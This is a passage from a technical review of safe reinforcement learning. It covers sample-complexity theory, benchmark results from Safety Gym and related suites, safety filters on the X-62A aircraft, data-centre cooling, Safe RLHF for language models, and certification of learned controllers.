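Suppose each step at the base earns 1 and each step in either region earns w. If w is below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If w is above 1, it stays in one region forever. If w is exactly 1, all patterns of movement score the same, including the bad ones. Unequal weights for the regions don't help, because the robot then ignores one of them.

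Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the multipliers keep changing after training and give them to the policy as part of the state. The robot then switches between behaviours and, with probability one, meets its requirements in the long run, though not at every moment.

### How much data a safe policy needs

One of the five questions in the review by Gu and colleagues was how much data it takes to find a safe policy, and they found that few studies addressed it. For problems with a limited number of states, theorists have since largely answered it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives near-optimal figures for learners with a perfect simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, do so for learners that gather their data by acting. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

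S·A·H³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε

S·A·H⁵/(ε²·ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and ζ the amount by which the most cautious policy stays under the budget. In both cases, the final policy's reward is within ε of the best with high probability.

With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the first formula gives 50 million episodes and the second 20 billion. The first matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint, so adding a constraint that allows small violations requires almost no extra episodes. The second matches the minimum for learners with a simulator in a closely related setting. Later algorithms can therefore do much better only on problems with special structure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward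 MDPs* (2025) has the same factor of 1/(ε²·ζ²) for systems that run indefinitely.

These figures describe the policy at the end of training. To measure violations during training, Liu and colleagues add up the amounts by which episodes exceed the budget, but let cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. A driver with a crash budget of 0.05 who alternates between policies with crash probabilities of 0.1 and 0 therefore has no total violation. A stricter measure, which they attribute to earlier work, counts only the excesses.

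A guarantee of "zero violation" may still allow crashes during training. According to Liaw and Plaut, such results usually assume a fallback policy that meets the constraint with a known margin. Suppose the fallback crashes in 1% of runs and the constraint allows crashes in 5%. The learner can then try an unknown policy in 4% of runs, chosen at random, and still meet the constraint even if that policy always crashes.

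*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that results about the average chance of catastrophe can be similarly misleading. If a learner has 100 catastrophes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, its average chance falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the damage keeps growing. The paper's algorithm drives the total chance towards zero, but it needs a mentor.

### From an average policy to the last one

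Many proofs for the Lagrangian method apply to a mixture of all the policies the algorithm produced. To use the mixture, an engineer has to store every policy and pick one at random, and that policy may be far over the budget. In practice, people use the last policy, which may be just as far over because the algorithm keeps oscillating.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove convergence for the last policy. Like several earlier methods, theirs adds a small bonus for acting randomly, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy. With a bonus weight of 1, the driver's best share of fast runs is

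x = 1/(1 + exp(0.1λ − 4))

This is 0.73 when λ is 30, 0.5 when it is 40 and 0.27 when it is 50. The driver no longer jumps from always fast to always slow, and λ now settles at 40 under the same update rule that made it oscillate. The bonus usually shifts the solution slightly, though not in this example.

Many earlier proofs assumed that a run could begin in any state, which is rarely realistic. Lu and colleagues list only one earlier method that handles several constraints without this assumption and has a stated rate. The number of calculations it needs grows with 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the allowed error. For their own simplest version, the number grows with 1/ε⁵, or with 1/ε^3.5 if the program first finds a very accurate policy for the initial multipliers. At the 1/ε^3.5 rate, making the error ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as much work, compared with ten billion times for the earlier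 method. A more cumbersome version, which solves an inner problem accurately at every step, achieves 1/ε². The oscillating last policy was therefore a sign of an immature theory. But Lu and colleagues count calculations rather than trials on an unknown system, and their methods don't make training safe.

### Keeping every episode within the budget

The method of Vignola and colleagues does cover training. For the car with uncertain brakes, it amounts to imagining many cars with different brakes, say 4.1, 4.7 and 5.6 m/s², and accepting only plans that are safe for all of them. The full method has four steps:

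1. Before any data arrive, the program draws M random models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process.
2. As data come in, it moves each model inside the range that the data still allow. When the brakes are known to lie between 4.8 and 5.2, the model with 4.1 moves to 4.8.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the expected cost within a slightly reduced budget in all M models. The policy must also visit states that are uncertain enough to be worth measuring.
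4. It stops when no safe policy would reveal enough, and returns the best safe policy it can find.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget. The program stops after at most about C·G³/ε² episodes, where C depends on the problem and G measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The proof assumes that the initial model's error has a known bound and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, for every model within that bound.

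The weak point is M. To be confident that one of the models is close enough to the truth, the program needs about

M = ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ)))

models, where δ is the permitted chance that none is close enough, n is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the initial model's error, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, M is about 66,000 for two state variables and 1.5 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

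In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the budget throughout training. A version that planned with only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks, just as the car that relies on the value 5 can hit the wall. Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled car, using several neural networks in place of the Gaussian process and data from earlier drives. In three repetitions, the car stayed within its budget and improved on its starting policy.

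### Conditions on both sides

Control theory's guarantees depend on prior knowledge too. Hsu and colleagues describe a guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular kind of failure, and they reject the objection that it promises "absolute safety". Developers of self-driving cars call the conditions in such a guarantee the operational design domain, which may include the weather, the roads and the time of day.

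| Guarantee | What someone must know first | What then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Robust safe set | A model and a bound on every disturbance | No failure at any time |
| Return requirement | The probability of each possible model | A way back with a chosen probability |
| Final CMDP policy with no violation | The states and actions, and some policy with room to spare | Average cost within the budget after training, with high probability |
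| Sampling-based learning | A bound on the initial model's error and a safe policy | Average cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability |

The robust safe set gives the strongest guarantee, but it requires a model and a disturbance bound. In industry these often come from experiments on the plant, and operators must keep those experiments safe by other means. A safe learner runs the experiments itself, as Feldbaum's dual controller was meant to, so its guarantee has to cover them too. Comparing it with control theory is therefore somewhat unfair to RL.

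Some recent control methods guarantee safety even during the experiments they use to learn about the system. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a controller for uncertain nonlinear systems that starts in a known safe set and stays safe at all times. It reduces its uncertainty to a chosen level with a finite number of measurements.

Vignola and colleagues would like to do without resets, and to replace the limit on average cost with one that holds at every step, for complex systems and general policies. No proof in the work described here rules out either, so these remaining gaps in learning theory may well be due to the field's youth. The need for prior knowledge will remain as the field matures, because the two-button problem has no solution.

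The choice of initial safe policies may also permanently limit performance. The method of Vignola and colleagues is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best policy it can reach from those initial policies through gradual, safe changes. If reaching a better policy would require passing through unsafe ones, more data from safe runs may never reveal it, and somebody would have to supply a better model or a different safe starting policy.

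## How well do safe reinforcement learning algorithms do in tests?

Many popular safe RL algorithms have no guarantee that covers training, so researchers can only judge them by running them. Since 2017 they have published several benchmark suites, which are shared sets of simulated tasks. The suites measure different things, and a poor score can result from the algorithm, its implementation, or the task.

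### A score that the agent cannot see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from the AI company DeepMind, presents small worlds made of square cells. In each, the agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function scores what the designers wanted. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays stuck for good. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still tests agents on five of these worlds, reports that the quick route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a detour earns 43 on both.

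Two deep RL algorithms of the time learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. *AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that such tests can seem unfair, because the agent never observes the score it is judged on. Even a perfect reward maximiser would push the box into the corner, so the failure shows a flaw in the reward, not the algorithm. Only one of the worlds tests whether an agent can explore safely, so the suite provides little evidence about algorithms that use a separate cost signal.

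### Three robots and a budget of 25

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Safety Gym, a suite of environments for testing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. It has three simulated robots: a point that can turn and drive, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo with twelve joint controls. Each robot must move to a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a goal, while avoiding obstacles such as fragile vases, moving objects and hazards, which are circles on the floor. The three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 environments. The layout changes at random for every run, so a robot cannot memorise a route.

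A run lasts 1,000 steps. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe adds 1 to the run's total, and the average total per run must not exceed 25. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps in each environment, and Doggo trained for 100 million.

Ray and colleagues compared Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits each change to the policy, with simple Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on cost. They added the penalty to two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, and also ran both without constraints. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each, scaled so that unconstrained PPO equals 1.

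| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over the cost limit | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO broke the limit in nearly every environment. The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess, but they gave up at least two thirds of the reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so by their rule CPO ranks below the Lagrangian methods.

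This reversed the 2017 result, in which CPO stayed close to its limit while the Lagrangian method overshot. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the reversal. Ray and colleagues point to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version had used, and they warn that hand-tuning may not have got the best performance from any of the algorithms.

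Doggo was the hardest robot to train safely. Unconstrained PPO taught it to walk, but PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward with it, and CPO exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. Since Doggo can learn to walk in the same simulator, the failure seems to lie with the constrained algorithms.

### What the budget permits

The test is the wrong measure for any machine that a single mistake can break. Its limit applies to the average over all runs, so a robot passes if it touches a vase in 25 steps of every run, or if it spends 500 steps among the hazards in one run out of twenty and is careful in the rest. Brushing against a vase also counts the same as hitting a moving object at full speed.

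During 10 million steps of training, a robot that keeps exactly to the limit is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, or 250,000. For Doggo, the total is 2.5 million. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the note that announced the suite, describes the aim as algorithms that are safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The tested algorithms cannot do that because, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, standard model-free methods that do not store old experience have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

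Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by counting every unsafe step from the beginning. Testing only the finished policy would miss these steps.

They chose the budget of 25, and a user can set a lower one. But the published scores measure only how well an algorithm keeps an average near 25, not whether it can avoid collisions.

### The same tasks four years later

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on newer simulation software and added robots and tasks, including some for several agents and some that rely on camera images. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments and kept the cost limit of 25. The single-agent algorithms collect 20,000 steps of experience for each round of updates.

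Safe RL algorithms did well on six tasks in which a simulated body earns reward for moving fast but must respect a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost, the measure of speed-limit violations, than unconstrained PPO, but earned 45% less reward. In Ji and colleagues' table, 44 of the 48 results for safe RL algorithms are within the cost limit and the worst is 2.4 times the limit, although they write that all the algorithms keep within it on these tasks.

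Moving among obstacles was harder. On the 20 easier tasks of this kind, eight constrained algorithms kept their average cost within the limit in only 73 of 160 cases. That count slightly understates how well the algorithms did, because the best policy's cost is often right at the limit, and chance can then push a good result slightly over. But in 32 cases the average cost was more than twice the limit.

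The ranking of the algorithms had also changed, and neither of the two approaches is now clearly better. CPO kept within the limit on all six speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on four. On the 20 obstacle tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept within it on 14, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on 8 each. CPO's cost also varied less during training than PPO-Lagrangian's.

Robots often had low cost because they did very little. In the task where the Doggo robot must reach goals among densely packed obstacles, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 42. None of the eight constrained algorithms earned more than 0.3, and seven had zero cost. Constrained algorithms had also failed with Doggo in 2019.

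### How much depends on the program

Ji and colleagues compared their own version of CPO with two versions by other programmers. On a task where a point robot drives to goals among hazards, the three versions earned 28%, 78% and 81% of unconstrained PPO's reward. All eight constrained algorithms in Ji and colleagues' library earned between 31% and 78% on the same task, so reward varied at least as much between versions of one algorithm as between different algorithms.

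Safety differed between implementations too. On a task where the car must press buttons, a first-order method called FOCOPS reached 6 times the safety limit in its inventors' code and 1.2 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' version. The inventors' code also earned far more reward, so the two programs in effect balanced reward and safety differently. Ji and colleagues had an interest in showing that their library works well, but differences this large make it risky to rank algorithms by scores copied from separate papers.

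Lagrangian methods also need careful tuning, because they are sensitive to the penalty's starting value and how fast it adjusts. Ji and colleagues tested a remedy from industrial control in which the penalty multiplier responds to the present error and its rate of change as well as the sum of past errors. This version spent less of its training far over the limit, but it still needs three well-chosen settings.

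Chance also affects test results. RL programs start from random numbers, called seeds, and Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) note in *safe-control-gym* that results can depend on these seeds as well as on tuning. If one training run in five goes badly wrong, there is about an even chance that three runs will all go well. Safety Gym's averages come from three runs per environment, which is enough to show CPO's consistent overshoot but not to rule out occasional disasters.

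The baseline for reward is also unreliable. Both suites express reward as a fraction of what unconstrained PPO earns, but a safe robot may be unable to earn that much, so PPO-Lagrangian's 24% in 2019 does not show how far it was from the best safe policy. The baseline can also be too low. When the point robot had to push a box, one constrained algorithm earned 5.3 times as much as PPO and stayed within the cost limit, which suggests mainly that PPO had learned the task badly.

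The tasks are also easier than they look because each of the robot's distance sensors in Safety Gym detects only one kind of object. The robot never has to work out whether an object is a goal or a hazard. Ji and colleagues accept that results from their simulated tasks may not carry over to complex real applications.

*GUARD* (2023), another suite built on Safety Gym, is also meant to make comparisons consistent. But each new suite can change the robots, tasks or code, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. Gu and colleagues found that few studies had examined how to test safe RL fairly, especially for industrial use.

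### Learned and classical controllers on the same machine

None of this shows how RL compares with control theory. Brunke and colleagues observed that earlier test suites had no common interface for safe RL and learning-based control that also supplied prior knowledge of the system. Yuan and colleagues, from the same laboratory in Toronto, built safe-control-gym to provide one. It simulates a cart balancing a pole, and a quadrotor that moves either only up and down or in a vertical plane. The controller must hold a position or follow a path while keeping states and inputs within limits. Researchers can give the controller the equations of motion or withhold them, and can add noise or change the machine's weight.

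Yuan and colleagues ran several controllers on the same tasks. One was a model predictive controller that learns corrections to its model from data. They deliberately gave it a bad model, with parameters overestimated by 150%. They compared it with PPO and SAC, another standard RL algorithm, neither of which had a model.

Before any training, the predictive controller performed as well as the RL programs did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. With enough training, both RL programs matched it on the cart, and PPO matched it on the quadrotor. The older methods did not do best on every test. The classical linear-quadratic regulator, which plans with a simplified linear model, followed the quadrotor's path with fairly large errors.

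Yuan and colleagues measured safety on the cart as the share of time the system spent outside its limits. The predictive controller and a barrier filter with a learned correction needed far fewer examples than PPO with a learned safety layer to reduce this share. After training, all three performed similarly well. Plain PPO also improved but did not match the two control-based methods.

In a harder test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside the permitted region. The right response is to follow the path as far as the limits allow. The learning predictive controller did so, but PPO with its safety layer struggled to balance following the path with staying within the limits.

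When the pole's length differed from what was expected, the two model-based controllers were less affected than the RL programs. They had no such advantage when the input was noisy. The predictive controller may have done worse because it issued commands less often, to save computing time. An RL program trained against an adversary that disturbed its inputs handled noise well, but was less robust to a change in the pole's length.

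Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the difference in data to the model, even though the model was poor. The equations for a cart and a quadrotor are well known, and neither system has more than six state variables, so these tasks suit control theory. The comparison shows how much a rough model helps, but not which approach would do better on a machine that nobody can model. Yuan and colleagues also did not try to find the best settings for each program.

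### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

If engineers do have a model, they can put a safety check around an RL program, and tests then mainly measure how much the check reduces performance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of check. In the example of the car 50 m from a wall at 20 m/s, the learner proposes to coast, but a barrier filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², and the brakes can deliver 5 m/s².

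- Replacement discards the proposal and substitutes a safe action, either a random one between 2.5 and 5 m/s² or full braking.
- Projection applies the safe action closest to the proposal, which is 2.5 m/s².
- Masking lets the learner choose only from the range between 2.5 and 5 m/s² in the first place.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six. They used the same safe set for each method and trained five RL algorithms ten times each. Random disturbances pushed the quadrotor, but always stayed within the bounds that the safety check assumed.

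The protected programs never left the safe set, during or after training. Unprotected versions of the same algorithms left it during training, even after their performance had levelled off. Because the disturbances stayed within the assumed bounds, the protected programs' record mainly confirms the mathematics and does not show whether a real quadrotor would match the model.

The differences in reward are more informative. On the quadrotor, replacement got a higher average reward than projection or masking, and it intervened less often than projection. Projection places the action on the edge of what is safe, which tends to leave few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave its optimisation problem with no solution, so it needed a fallback. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, and no efficient general method exists for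 it when the safe inputs form a complicated shape.

The protected programs learned about as fast as the unprotected ones or faster, and they did better at the start because they had fewer bad actions to try. When Krasowski and colleagues added a fixed penalty for each intervention, the programs using replacement and those using projection both received more reward than the average of the unprotected programs. But both tasks only require the machine to stay near one position. Krasowski and colleagues want tests on more complex tasks before anyone generalises from these results, and their way of representing the safe set takes too much computation for machines with many state variables.

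### Tests in 2026

Some recent tests require more than a low average cost at the end of training. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on many tasks and then freeze it. The network adapts to a new task by using the record of its earlier attempts as an additional input. The expected cost must stay within the budget in every attempt, including the first, so a robot can't learn the new task through a long series of accidents.

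The tests include simulated bodies that must stay under a speed limit and robots whose goals and obstacles lie outside the range seen in training. Moeini and colleagues report that their method, SCARED, earned more reward and behaved more safely as its record of attempts grew, and that it outperformed earlier methods for adapting to new tasks. Users can also make the robot take more or less risk by changing its budget for unsafe behavior, without retraining. However, the budget applies only to attempts on the new task, and the network can still act unsafely while it trains on other tasks beforehand.

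Rao et al. and Wendl et al. also reported good safety results in 2026, but their tests use different machines, costs and limits from Safety Gym, so the difference in scores can't be used to measure seven years of progress.

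## Where is safe reinforcement learning in use, and what would certify it?

In 2022 Gu and colleagues found that most applications of RL were "merely simulations that do not take safety into account". Since then, RL programs have flown a fighter aircraft and cooled working data centres, but in most of the physical cases below, safety comes from a conventional layer around the learned controller rather than from a safe RL algorithm.

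### Learned pilots in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force's Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, software agents piloted it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. In September 2023, they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

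Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, describes their training in *Autonomy for the World*. The agents learned by RL in simulators, fighting millions of dogfights a day against a league of ever stronger opponents. All the trial and error took place on computers, but engineers revised the agents between flights. For example, test pilots found that an early agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance from the target, and the engineers built it into the training.

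A system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s protects the X-62A in flight by monitoring more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. This is a Simplex-style switch with a human as the final backup. The school left the system unchanged for what its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called "completely unproven robots". The system also sped up the research, because engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours.

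Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the whole programme made only 21 test flights. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of them, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The agents also changed during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

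*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights in April 2026, in which agents used data from an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit. A pilot on board can take over with a switch. Neither account says that the agents learned by RL, so these flights show that the use of AI pilots is spreading, but not necessarily the use of RL.

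### A barrier filter in the same aircraft

The safety trips end the experiment whenever they act. A control barrier function can instead correct the controller gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of such a filter on the X-62A, with a human pilot as the primary controller.

The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h during the turn. As in the blending method of Cao and colleagues, it mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is λ = exp(−β·h), which rises to 1 as h falls to 0 at the safety boundary. The setting β determines how early the filter intervenes.

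Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the first two but exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but its model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag, and the real response is more complicated and overshot the command. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Singletary and colleagues say that the guarantees depend on the model; Singletary heads a company that develops such safety filters.

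Such a filter can also supervise a learned controller, but the evidence so far comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed one around a neural network in a detailed model of the X-62A. The network had learned by RL to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. When another aircraft was in the way, the filter supplied the evasive manoeuvre.

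### Cooling data centres

Cooling is more forgiving than air combat, because temperatures change slowly and the old controller can still take over. The best-known case may not be RL. Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system in which, every five minutes, neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of actions will use. The system picks the combination that uses the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints, and the local control system verifies the choice. This resembles model predictive control, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without better evidence from a primary source.

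The survey does count live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, reported in 2022. The RL program recommended setpoints, such as a water temperature, for the existing controllers to follow. It could guarantee the constraints on its own actions by choosing only setpoints within the permitted range, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings would meet their constraints. If it found no safe action, it handed control back to the building's usual operating sequence.

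Data-centre operators have also avoided exploring on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use from a simulator-based approach. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from offline RL in a production data centre. Offline RL learns from records of past operation, which makes it inherently safe during training, as Wachi and colleagues note. The trained policy can still be unsafe if it takes the plant into conditions the records don't cover.

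*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a more cautious route to production. Engineers first train the policy in simulation and develop "guardrails" that stop it from violating temperature or power limits. They then test the policy with real control hardware. Next, it runs in "shadow mode" in a working data centre, where it receives live data and calculates decisions but does not act on them. It gradually takes over only if those decisions compare well with the existing controller's.

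Researchers have also tried safe RL methods on cooling. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a learner that started by imitating an existing controller and had its actions corrected afterwards, in effect by a safety filter. This learner violated temperature limits far less often than one that only had penalties in its reward, and it still saved a lot of power.

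The energy figures provide little evidence about safety and are hard to compare even as measures of savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may not indicate what other operators can achieve.

### Walking robots and cars

Learned controllers are also used on legged robots outside the laboratory. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation and transferred it to the real machine. Simulated falls damage nothing, so the training needed no safety guarantee. Boston Dynamics has described a hybrid for its robot Spot, in which a learned policy adjusts a model predictive controller. In both cases, bystanders are protected by conventional measures such as speed limits, distance and a stop button, not by a constrained RL algorithm.

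Driving is harder to assess because the companies publish little about where they use RL. In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed splitting the task between a learned policy and a planner that does not learn. The policy decides what the car should try to do, such as overtake or give way, and the planner turns that decision into a path under hard constraints. One of their reasons was that if accidents are extremely rare, a learner that relies on an average penalty for them gets almost no information from ordinary driving.

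### Chatbots with a cost constraint

Safe RL algorithms have a more direct role in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL adjusts the language model to increase its reward. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making poison would help the user who requested them but would also be harmful.

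Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two. People judge which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. One model learns a reward R from the first judgements, and another learns a cost C from the second, with positive values for harmful answers and negative values for harmless ones. In its simplest form, the training problem is

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ 0

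This is a constrained Markov decision process, and the training solves it with the Lagrangian method.

"Safe" here means that the answers score as harmless on average under a learned model of human judgement. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the constraint holds despite the very harmful answer. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but does not remove it. The cost model can also be inaccurate on unfamiliar requests, which some users look for.

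Later methods change the training more than the meaning of "safe". SACPO, by Wachi and colleagues in 2024, trains for one goal and then the other, instead of balancing both in a single RL loop. A 2025 method by Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues adds a statistical test to keep the average cost under its limit with a chosen confidence. The test guards against errors from too small a sample of answers, but not against errors in the cost model.

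### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Certification determines whether a system meets the criteria for its class. Hobbs and colleagues cite the rule in commercial aviation that the most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this, because an aircraft type would have to fly about three billion hours without a failure to establish such a rate with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 300 years, and a significant change to the software could restart the count.

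Certifiers rely heavily on analysis. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and show that their tests exercise all of that code. For a conventional flight controller, they can also calculate gain and phase margins.

A neural network fits this process badly. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and nobody can trace a requirement to any one of them. Measuring code coverage is almost useless, because a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run all of its code. In RL, much of the specification is in the reward, which may not express what the engineers wanted. If the controller keeps learning in service, it soon differs from the version the certifier examined.

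Engineers can still analyse the system around the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applied an established hazard analysis method to a neural network controller with a run time assurance layer. Analysts using this method list unsafe control actions, identify what could lead to each, and derive safety requirements from them. The analysis can show what the safety layer must prevent, but it does not prove that the network behaves well.

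In April 2024, after the X-62A dogfights, the Test Pilot School's commandant, James Valpiani, said that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024). Without one, machine learning can fly an experimental aircraft with a safety pilot but not an airliner.

### What the rules have added since 2022

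Gu and colleagues knew of no industrial standard for deploying RL in 2022 and left the matter to future research. Regulators and standards bodies have since written a good deal about machine learning, but little of it is specific to RL:

- **Aviation.** The European regulator, EASA, issued guidance in 2024 for systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. It left RL for later. The American regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap the same year that separates systems whose learning ends before they enter service from those that continue to learn.
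- **Functional safety.** ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI inside a safety function, and also conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The standards bodies planned a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them.
- **Industrial robots.** ISO 10218, revised in 2025, requires reliable safety functions, such as protective stops. In principle, a learned policy can plan an arm's movements if these functions work independently of it.
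- **Road vehicles.** ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) asks developers for a reasoned case, with evidence, that errors by an AI component do not create unreasonable risk.

The review's remark is therefore out of date for machine learning in general, but still largely right for RL. It was also slightly too pessimistic in 2022, because ASTM International already had a standard for run time assurance on unmanned aircraft, and a run time assurance layer can guard a learned controller.

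### Is a certified filter enough?

Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance a "near-term certification path" because the certifier can concentrate on the filter. If the filter works, even a badly trained policy can only waste time or fuel. On this view, nobody needs to certify the learner, so the lack of a standard for RL matters less.

But the filter itself needs thorough verification, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" They also don't regard run time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantees of run time assurance fail when the real system departs far enough from the model, as happened on a small scale when the X-62A exceeded 4 g.

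Sensing is a bigger obstacle. An aircraft's instruments measure its altitude and position directly. A car's filter needs input on whether there is a child behind a parked van, and the component that recognises children is usually a neural network too. The certified filter then depends on a perception system that still has to be certified. For a chatbot, nobody can write down a dynamics model or a formula for the boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

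A filter also needs a safe fallback. The X-62A can return control to a pilot, and a cooling program can return it to the old controller. A driverless car on a motorway has neither, and stopping in its lane may be dangerous. A filter can therefore be enough where engineers have a good model, direct measurements and a reliable fallback. Conventional control also works best under those conditions, so the machines that would benefit most from learning are often the hardest to protect with a filter.

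## Why did the two research communities develop apart?

Putting a safety filter around a learned controller draws on two research communities that had little to do with each other for decades. Both descend from Richard Bellman's dynamic programming. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) trace one line of descent in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*. Bellman dealt with unknown parameters by adding the controller's beliefs about them to the state, so the controller could plan its own learning, as in Feldbaum's dual control. The calculation was far too large for most problems, and researchers' approximations to it eventually became reinforcement learning (RL).

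### One function with two uses

Without its disturbances and limits, the chemical reaction from earlier sections follows new x = 2x + u. If each step costs x² + u², dynamic programming gives the best rule, u = −1.62x, and the total cost still to come, J = 4.24x². Under this rule, the deviation x shrinks to 38% of its size at every step, and J falls by exactly the cost of the step just taken.

Vernade and colleagues point out that J therefore has two uses. With its sign reversed, it is the value function that RL programs estimate. It is also a Lyapunov function, so it can be used to prove that the reaction returns to its set value. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions*, a paper cited in *CBF-RL* (2025), draws a similar link for safety in its title.

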